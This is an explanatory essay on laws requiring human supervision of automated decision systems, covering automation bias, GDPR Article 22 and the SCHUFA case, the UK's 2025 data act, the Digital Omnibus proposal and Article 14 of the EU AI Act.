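# Requiring human supervision of AI systems: the regulatory debate over technical decisions and ethical judgements

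## What a rule requiring human supervision asks for

Human oversight, also called human supervision, means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. Lawmakers have taken it up because software now helps to decide who gets a loan, a job, a welfare payment or medical treatment, and which target a weapon strikes. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, and EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies that call for some kind of human oversight or involvement.

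A case from Michigan explains much of the demand for human supervision. The state's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. When they didn't answer, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without any employee looking at the file. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where an employee had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud. The audit was not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the review. Still, the gap is large, and many accusations were false even after a person had reviewed them.

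Arguments about such rules often treat two questions as one: whether a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate, and whether some judgements should stay with people even where a reviewer adds nothing to accuracy. Trials and audits can do much to answer the first question, but they cannot settle who ought to make a moral judgement.

### What the person can do, and when

A law that requires only that "a human must supervise" doesn't specify what that person may do. Take a bank that uses an AI system to sort loan applications. The law could give a loan officer the power to decide, so that the officer grants or refuses each loan after the software makes a recommendation. It could give the officer the power to check the software's output and correct it where it looks wrong. A reviewer's departure from the system's recommendation is called an override. Or the law could give someone the power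 to stop, either by holding back a single refusal before the letter goes out or by switching off the whole system. A person can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a factory worker beside an emergency button can stop a robot but has no say in what it builds.

The timing of supervision matters as much. Before the bank uses the system, someone can test it, limit it or decide not to launch it. During operation, someone can check applications as they pass through. After a complaint, someone can reopen the applicant's file. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on oversight during operation. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains that a person can still step in at that stage before the output takes effect. Review after a complaint helps only people who know that a machine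 was involved and who object. The quality of that review is also hard to judge. EU data protection law gives people a right to obtain human intervention, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the right comes with no guidance on how to assess whether the human did the job well.

Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers who put a human into a process rarely say what that person is for, and they list nine possible purposes. The person may correct mistakes, act as a backstop when the machine breaks down, give reasons to those affected, protect their dignity, or carry the liability. The person may also stand in for other people and their values, deliberately slow the process down, preserve a job, or connect the system to its users. A regulator could want several of these even at the expense of accuracy. A trial in which reviewers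 fail to reduce errors is therefore strong evidence against a rule meant to reduce errors, but hardly any evidence against a rule meant to let a dismissed worker dispute the decision with a person.

### In the loop and on the loop

Most of the debate distinguishes between a human in the loop, who must act on each case before anything takes effect, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can intervene. An expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines for the European Commission add a "human in command", who decides whether and how to use the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis in the Polish legal publication In Principle, illustrates this role with software that sets pay rises. The person in command would check whether the overall results stay within a chosen measure of parity, without reviewing individual rises.

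Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the "loop" metaphors hide what matters, and they replace them with a causal test of whether the process can still produce a decision without the person. If it can't, the person is in the loop and the role is "constitutive". If it can, but the person is able to prevent or change the decision, the person is on the loop and the role is "corrective". They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch.

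An older scale of automation places two designs as neighbouring steps. In one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. In the other, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The two may look almost identical on the screen, but if the operator falls asleep, only the veto design lets the computer carry out its suggestions.

A gate may well be safer for a single irreversible act, but Baum and Laux argue that a switch can protect people better. A loan officer who has to confirm four hundred machine-made refusals before going home is in the loop by any definition, but if the officer clicks "confirm" each time without reading, the applicants have gained nothing. This is rubber-stamping, the formal approval of an output without real examination. A supervisor who signs nothing but has training, access to the system's records, time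 to study them and the authority to suspend the system might notice that refusals doubled after a software update, which no one reading a single file could see. Baum and Laux draw a legal distinction from this between data protection law, which read literally is about whether a human was present in the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires systems that people can oversee effectively.

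Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a compatible point about hospitals in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. A radiologist can correct the system's report on one patient, but someone has to review results in bulk over days or weeks to notice that the system has slowly become less accurate, or that it treats one group of patients worse than another. The paper therefore proposes dividing oversight among several people: some to watch outputs as they appear, some to watch the system's overall behaviour, and some to enforce the rules and contracts that govern it.

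This conceptual argument shows that a person's presence does not guarantee protection, but not how often a well-placed supervisor does better than a bored one. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that taking people out of routine work leaves them with less practice and the harder task of staying alert. A system can also act too fast for a supervisor to intervene. For example, no driver can veto an emergency braking manoeuvre as the car performs it. But a person can set the braking sensitivity beforehand, look at how the car behaved and revise the setting, which Baum and Laux count as a form of being on the loop, exercised in advance.

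Sometimes one person holds both roles, as when the officer who approves each loan is also supposed to notice that the system has gone wrong. Baum and Laux see a conflict there, because someone who is part of a process loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest putting an independent overseer at a higher level, or having the software show where the officer's judgement departs from an outside benchmark.

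In either position, a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, rather than rubber-stamping, if they have the competence, information, time and authority to reach a different result. The EDPS adopts a similar list from earlier research and adds that the reviewer's intentions have to fit the task. It gives the example of Poland's public employment service, which between 2014 and 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. On paper, advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and managers in some offices discouraged or forbade overrides. Meaningful review takes resources, and a later checklist by the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter arrangements where the risk to people is low.

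### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with time and authority may rely too much on the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Despite contrary evidence, the reviewer may follow wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that attributes the bias to people using the machine's signal as a substitute for looking carefully themselves.

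Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both forms in one experiment. They asked 120 students near the end of their medical degrees to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients each, on a simulated hospital system. Every case contained one drug that the patient should not have received. Students missed it 49.1% of the time without computer alerts and 8.3% of the time with correct alerts. When the system failed to flag the drug, they missed it 77.8% of the time. False alarms had an even larger effect. Students withheld a safe drug in 64.3% of the cases where the system wrongly warned against it, compared with 7.4% without alerts. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system. Practising doctors might do better, but the instruction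 to check was not enough to prevent these errors.

The problem does not fade as machines improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review in which people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because people tend to stop checking a system that is almost always right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are held accountable for the result.

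People can also err the other way and reject good advice because it came from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The AI Act names only automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, worry that singling out this bias pushes reviewers to overcorrect. They also offer a more charitable reading, in which the legislator chose to accept some human error so that humans would keep making the decisions. On that reading, we could not judge the law's success by the error rate alone.

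### A loan, and the two kinds of question inside it

A single loan decision involves both technical and ethical questions. Technical questions are about facts or predictions, and people can in principle check the answers against what happens. Ethical questions are about what matters, how much it matters, or what people owe one another, and outcome data alone can't settle them.

Suppose that a customer who defaults costs €10,000. Suppose also that refusing someone who would have repaid is a wrong valued at €2,500, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Write *p* for the probability that an applicant will default. Lending then has an expected cost of *p* × 10,000, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 2,500. The bank should refuse when lending is the more expensive of the two, which happens when

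*p* > 2,500 / (10,000 + 2,500) = 20%.

An applicant has an estimated 25% chance of default. Lending has an expected cost of €2,500 and refusing has one of €1,875, so the bank refuses. Someone might argue that the €2,500 assigned to a wrongful refusal covers only the bank's lost profit, and that it should also include the applicant's loss from not buying a van or starting a business. If a wrongful refusal is valued at €5,000 instead, the threshold for refusal rises to 5,000 / 15,000, or 33%. Refusing the same applicant now has an expected cost of €3,750, so the bank should lend, even though the estimated chance of default is still 25%.

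Whether the 25% is accurate is a technical question. Of a thousand borrowers given that figure, about 250 should default. In practice this is harder to check, because a bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The choice between €2,500 and €5,000 is ethical, because data can show how a refusal affects an applicant's income but not how much the bank owes it to the applicant to take that effect into account.

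*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard general rule and notes that costs need not be money; they can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness. It can therefore be right to act as if something were true when it probably isn't, as when a card company blocks a large payment that is most likely honest. A well-known set of German credit records in the UCI Machine Learning Repository treats accepting a bad customer as five times worse than rejecting a good one. This implies refusing applicants who have more than a one in six chance, about 17%, of being bad customers. Elkan explains the two numbers informally as the bank's lost principal and its lost profit, without including the rejected customer's own loss.

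The structure is the same when the stakes are higher. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to keep each kidney from a deceased donor in the normal sequence of offers or route it outside that sequence. A model estimates the probability that the kidney belongs in the sequence. The threshold for keeping it there depends on how bad it is to divert a kidney wrongly, relative to keeping one wrongly. As the paper raises that ratio from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%. Without the ratio, there is no threshold. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds this into its exercises for AI models. One exercise gives the premium for insuring a factory machine, but not what an uninsured breakdown would cost. The correct response is to give the probability of failure, point out the missing cost and decline to decide.

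Philosophers who write about "inductive risk", the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, doubt that experts or machines can supply the probability and leave the values entirely to somebody else. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes one of them, Douglas, on tests of whether dioxins harm animals. A scientist who sets a standard of proof also sets the balance between false alarms and missed dangers. Too many false alarms lead to overregulation of the chemicals, and too many misses lead to underregulation. So the "fact" that reaches the decision-maker may already contain a value judgement. The paper's remedy is to use decision rules that work with the remaining uncertainty, instead of accepting a single hypothesis and rejecting the rest. This helps, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

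Supervision is difficult in practice because the two parts usually reach the supervisor as a single result. A loan officer who sees "refuse" on a screen doesn't see the 25% or the €2,500. If the officer overrides the refusal, the bank's records will look the same whether the officer spotted a factual mistake or placed a higher value on the applicant's loss. Someone probably set the valuation months earlier, when configuring the system. A rule that requires a person at the end of the process may therefore leave nobody in charge of the ethical part, unless that person can see the valuation and has the authority to change it.

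### What supporters expect and what opponents object

Supporters expect human supervision to reduce errors, because a person can know things that the data leave out. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a treatment whose estimated risk assumes that blood transfusions are available; a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness will set the estimate aside. In Principle holds that only people can grasp the broader context in which a system operates, even where the system is better at the task itself. Supporters also want someone who can answer for the decision. They want the affected person to be able to hear reasons and reply to them, which they regard as part of treating people with dignity. In medicine, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that "the final decision should remain with humans". Supporters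 also want someone able to stop the machine when it malfunctions, as a pilot takes over from an autopilot. Gaube and colleagues report that people across many fields increasingly see human oversight as a critical safeguard, perhaps the final one.

Opponents object first to the cost and delay of human supervision. Reviewers need salaries and time, and *In Principle*, which defends the requirement, concedes that real human awareness may slow many systems down or even halt them. Opponents also expect worse decisions, because they doubt that people can supervise a machine that outperforms them, and a reviewer who overrides correct outputs does harm. Laux and Ruschemeier note that such mistakes harm both the organisation using the system and the people it decides about. Finally, opponents argue that supervision can give false reassurance. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement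 can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The EDPS adds that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they count on a reviewer to catch its errors, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* raises the concern that the reviewer will gradually lose the skill to do so. Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms whom Crootof and colleagues quote, argues that oversight requirements often lend legitimacy to governments' use of faulty algorithms without fixing the faults.

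## The right not to be judged by a machine alone: European and British data protection law

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces Europe's restriction on decisions by machine to France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely on the basis of automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 widened this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and contains the rule in Article 22, which also explicitly mentions profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work.

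### How Article 22 works

Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that rests "solely on automated processing" and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant decisions, the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruiting without any human involvement. Most online advertising falls outside the rule.

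Article 22 is worded as a right but works as a ban. The EU's data protection authorities read it that way in their 2017 guidelines. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an organisation can violate the article even if nobody affected invokes it. This matters because people often don't know that software decided their case.

An organisation may leave the decision to a machine only if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. It may use sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion, in such decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

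An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also provide safeguards, including at least the person's rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards, and the CJEU held that these must include the same three rights.

If a bank's software refuses an online loan application within seconds, and the bank can rely on the contract exception, nobody has to look at the application first. The applicant can then ask for a person to review the refusal, explain that the missed payments on record belong to a former flatmate, and dispute the decision. If a loan officer had examined the application before the bank refused it, Article 22 would not have applied, and the applicant would have had no right under it to have the refusal reviewed. Human review therefore takes a decision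 outside the ban when it happens beforehand, and making it available afterwards is one of the conditions for automating the decision.

People can't easily contest a decision without knowing how the machine reached it. The GDPR therefore requires organisations to disclose automated decision-making and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies have often answered that their formulas are trade secrets. Rijo reports that the Court of Justice limited this defence in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and if it claims a trade secret, it must submit that claim to an authority or a court. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

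### The reviewer who only clicks

Under the 2017 guidelines, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a human gives it only a token review. A literal reading of the word would let a bank avoid the ban by paying an employee to rubber-stamp every refusal. A regulator can apply the guidelines' standard only if it finds out what the employee actually does.

Two companies can also split the work, with one computing a score and the other issuing the refusal. This happened in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the case gave the Court its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

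SCHUFA calculates the probability that a consumer will meet payment obligations and sends it to lenders and other business customers. A woman identified in the judgment as OQ applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

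OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner, who declined to act, and she then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw that she could get a proper explanation from neither SCHUFA nor the lender. SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated but said that it decided nothing, and on that view it didn't owe her the explanation that goes with an automated decision. The lender made the decision but couldn't explain the formula because it had never seen it. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could be the decision.

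The Court found that all three conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, and the calculation was plainly automated. On the third condition, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, regardless of who signed the refusal letter. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision where the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It added that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies circumvent Article 22.

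SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The obvious candidate was a German provision on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because the provision regulated the use of scores, not their production.

After SCHUFA, a lender's loan officer no longer exempts the credit agency from the rules on automated decisions if the officer nearly always follows the agency's score. The case involved three parties, and the Court left open how closely a lender must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The reasoning would seem to fit a single bank whose scoring department supplies scores to its own loan officers, though the judgment doesn't address that case. The test also covers some careful reviewers, because if a score is usually right, an officer who studies every file will agree with it nearly as often as one who studies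 none. A high rate of agreement shows how much the score matters to applicants, which was the Court's concern, but not whether the officer considered each case.

Regulators have found it easier to act where there was no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, which Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* ranks as the second-largest fine under the GDPR. Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French authority, the CNIL, had passed on complaints from more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber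 EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the company has stopped the violations and has appealed. The events date from 2018 to 2022 and the drivers first complained in 2020, so even this clear case took about six years to produce a fine.

### Britain: allowed, with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

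In Britain, the general ban survives mainly for sensitive data. A bank that uses ordinary financial records to make automated loan decisions no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the customer explicitly consented. It needs only one of the general legal grounds for using personal data, provided it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. With these four safeguards, software can normally refuse a loan without human involvement, whereas under EU law the same refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies.

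The British law is also more explicit than Article 22 about token reviewers. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Parliament wrote into statute what EU regulators had put only into guidelines. But the test matters less in Britain than in the EU, because adding a real reviewer may exempt an EU company from a ban but exempts a British company only from a set of safeguards. British companies therefore have less reason to hire reviewers or to fake a review.

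With Parliament's approval, ministers may issue regulations that classify particular kinds of cases as having, or lacking, meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out sham reviews or to declare a very thin review sufficient. The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so an officer who has that opportunity is enough to meet the bar, even if the officer never uses it.

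On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, opened a consultation on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance is part of its work on what the test means in practice. Chambers, a legal publisher, says employers must ensure that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. In an accompanying impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The Act is fully in force, but employers and lenders have had to apply its central test while the guidance is still in draft.

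### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would reword Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of forbidding them with exceptions.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban to make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, also criticised the shift. Logically, "no, unless A, B or C" and "yes, but only if A, B or C" permit the same decisions, but the wording matters in doubtful cases because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly. A right that belongs to a person also differs from a list of conditions addressed to companies, even when both lead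 to the same result in ordinary cases.

A second change in the proposal, which lenders would probably notice more, concerns the word "necessary" in the contract exception. On a strict reading, a bank that employs loan officers never needs to leave the decision to software, because one of them could make it. The Commission wants to clarify that the availability of a human decision-maker does not rule out automation, so such a bank could still invoke the exception.

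The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have resisted the first change and largely accepted the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the new structure. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the compromise text kept both the prohibition, with limited exemptions, and the clarification about contracts. A further draft from May (Council of the EU, 2026) still contained the clarification. If the final law follows these drafts, Article 22 will look much as it does today but leave more room to automate decisions about loans and other contracts.

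None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin once the Parliament has its own position. It still had none the next day, when White reported on the agreement in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores them on privacy. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, the 2016 text of Article 22 applies, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

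### Is there a right to a human decision?

When the Dutch authority announced the Uber fine, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes her as saying that a computer should not decide on its own when the consequences for a person are major. She presented this as a matter of principle and did not claim that human reviewers would have made fewer mistakes.

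One argument for this principle is based on dignity. Refusing someone a loan or removing them from their job for suspected fraud also passes judgement on whether they are reliable or honest. When a score is used, that judgement is based on their resemblance to other people. As the CJEU describes SCHUFA's method, the agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as the group did. On the dignity view, when a lot is at stake, people are owed the attention of someone who can understand their account of themselves and be persuaded by it, even if the machine's prediction about them is correct.

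Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case against such a right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Writing mainly about decisions by the state, Huq examines four possible justifications: human decisions might be more accurate across the population; people might have an interest in taking part in decisions about themselves and in hearing reasons; machine decisions might be insufficiently reasoned or tailored to the individual; and machine decisions might harm third parties. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision, and argues that the limits on machine decisions should depend on what predictive tools can technically do. Within those limits, Huq would give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which Huq considers a better way to deal with unfair procedure, invasion of privacy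 and discrimination.

In statistics, a score is calibrated if events to which it assigns a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If a tenth of all borrowers default, software that gives every applicant a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a lender choose between them. Huq's right has to require more than calibration, since it is also supposed to prevent discrimination.

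A numerical example shows why Huq's approach is still attractive. Suppose a bank once lent to 1,000 people whom its software gave a 25% risk of default, and 250 of them defaulted, so the score looks accurate. But 800 of these borrowers were employees, of whom 120 (15%) defaulted, and 200 had recently started a business, of whom 130 (65%) defaulted. If the bank now refuses everyone with a score above 20%, it turns away employees whose true risk is below that limit. A loan officer who reads one file at a time has almost no chance of noticing this. An auditor with the repayment records could find it in an afternoon, and correcting the score would help hundreds of people who would never have thought to complain.

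Huq's argument is therefore stronger on accuracy. A right to a human decision is a poor remedy for errors that show up only across many cases, and employees in Michigan failed to catch many of the false fraud accusations they reviewed. European law already contains part of the alternative. The preamble to the GDPR calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures that correct inaccurate data, minimise errors and prevent discrimination. In SCHUFA, the CJEU held that any national law authorising automated decisions must include such duties alongside the right to human intervention. The four safeguards in the British Act, by contrast, cover only information, representations, intervention and contestation, although the general duty to keep personal data accurate still applies.

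The appeal to dignity is weakest where it assumes that any human will do. If an employee rubber-stamps the software's decision, the applicant gets no more attention than if no employee were involved. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto criticise a "human exceptionalism" in EU law that favours human decisions because human flaws are familiar, and that may entrench bad practices merely because humans follow them. They also ask what makes human intervention legitimate, and whether mere presence creates accountability or is largely symbolic. If dignity requires attention, it supports a right to a reviewer with time and authority, but not a rule that a nominal reviewer can satisfy.

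Two parts of the dignity argument survive Huq's criticism, and one is the right to be heard. Calibration describes how a score performs across many people, but the woman in the SCHUFA case had a complaint about her own file. She may have known things about its entries that the database did not contain, and she needed someone to receive that information and act on it. The right to be heard therefore requires a person to respond when an applicant objects, which is roughly what Article 22 already demands for automated contracts. It does not require a person to examine every application in advance.

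The other part concerns the ethical question inside the decision, which in the earlier loan example was how much the applicant's loss should count when the bank sets its threshold for refusal. Huq's right would let the applicant challenge the estimated risk but not the threshold. Human intervention doesn't guarantee that the threshold can be reconsidered either. An employee at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score but has no say over a bank's threshold, and a junior loan officer may have none either. An applicant who objects to the threshold needs access to someone who can change it or make an exception. Data protection law leaves open the moral question of whether people are owed such an exception as a matter of individual justice.

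## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: systems built so that people can oversee them

Article 22 of the GDPR matters once an organisation leaves a decision to a machine. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns an earlier stage, the design of the system. It requires companies to build every high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act became law in 2024, but this rule doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to the first systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amendment that took effect six days before that date, postponed it.

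### What the provider builds and what the deployer organises

A system can count as high-risk if it serves a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or asylum decisions. It can also count as high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

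The Act splits the work of oversight between the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider has to make oversight possible by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The German engineering association VDE lists further duties under the same article, including suspending the system if a risk or malfunction appears.

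If a company uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, the tool's provider has to give recruiters a way to understand the ranking and depart from it. The company has to pick a recruiter who knows how the tool works and is allowed to contradict it. Both are necessary because an "override" button is useless if the recruiter's manager forbids its use, and even a well-trained recruiter can do little with a tool that shows only a list of names.

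Apart from one rule on biometric identification, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output, and a provider can often comply by putting a human on the loop. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They are meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Article 14 is therefore mostly a safety rule, and evidence that reviewers don't reduce errors would count heavily against it. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because the article also aims to protect fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, which can't be measured by an error count alone.

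Providers of systems for listed uses can also avoid the requirements, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm and providers make that assessment themselves before launch. One ground for exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too heavily even on a system meant only to support them. A provider can thus avoid the Act's safeguard against automation bias by pointing to a human reviewer who may have that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check for automation bias before they claim the exemption.

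### The five abilities of an overseer

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply a system that enables its overseers to do five things, each "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*, official online version). Suppose the hiring company receives 400 applications, and its tool ranks them and proposes the top 40 for interview.

The recruiter must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. To help the recruiter understand the tool, the provider might disclose that it was tested on applications for office jobs and handles career breaks badly. For monitoring, the tool needs to display results across many applicants and compare them over time. Otherwise, the recruiter won't notice if applicants over fifty disappear from the top 40 after a software update.

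The recruiter must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For example, a CV may look better because the tool has ranked it third. The provider could put a warning about this on the login page, or it could design the screen so that the recruiter reads the CV and can form a judgement before seeing the rank.

Next, the recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that an applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well, that they did better than 80% of the other applicants, or that their CV resembles those of past employees. Under the second meaning, a weak applicant could score 80 and look strong if all 400 applicants were weak. A recruiter who doesn't know which meaning is right can't sensibly agree or disagree with the score.

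The recruiter must be free not to use the tool in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, the recruiter must be able to interview the applicant ranked 312th, set aside the whole ranking for an unusual job, or withdraw a rejection the tool has already sent.

Finally, the recruiter must be able to intervene in the tool's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the system must halt in a safe state. If the tool sends out rejections every night, for example, stopping it should leave the remaining applications open, not delete them or treat them as refused.

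These abilities give the recruiter considerable control over individual results but less over the value judgements built into the tool, such as how heavily to weigh an unbroken employment record against years spent caring for a parent. The recruiter can overrule the tool for applicants who lose out because of that weighting, but none of the five abilities lets the recruiter change it.

### Two people for a biometric match

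Article 14 contains one much stricter rule, which requires humans in the loop. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

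The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 10% × 10% = 1% of them, so 1,000 false matches lead to 10 wrongful actions instead of 100. But their mistakes may not be independent, since both look at the same blurred picture and know that the software has found a match. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will confirm 5% of false matches, and if the second only countersigns, the rate stays at 10%.

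The rule also means that more genuine matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, the pair will reject almost 10%, since both have to agree. This is easier to accept when the system is used to find shoplifters than when it is used to find a missing child.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police may sometimes have to act before a second reviewer is available, but the exception covers the fields in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. In a country that makes full use of the exception, police might need no reviewers under this rule, while a shopping centre with a lawful face recognition system would need two.

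### What "effective" and "aware" leave open

The Act sets no measure of effective oversight, so if the recruiter notices half of the tool's bad rankings, an inspector can't look up whether that is enough.

Article 14's provision on automation bias is also cautious. During the legislative process, the European Parliament called for safety by design and meaningful oversight based on training "in order to overcome such automation bias". The final Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since many of the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed wrong alerts despite a warning about them.

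Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this duty as an obligation to display a notice. They argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, measures to raise awareness have to work, and evidence that overseers were biased could show that the provider had failed. This stricter reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it, and the legislator could easily have written "prevent" if it meant that.

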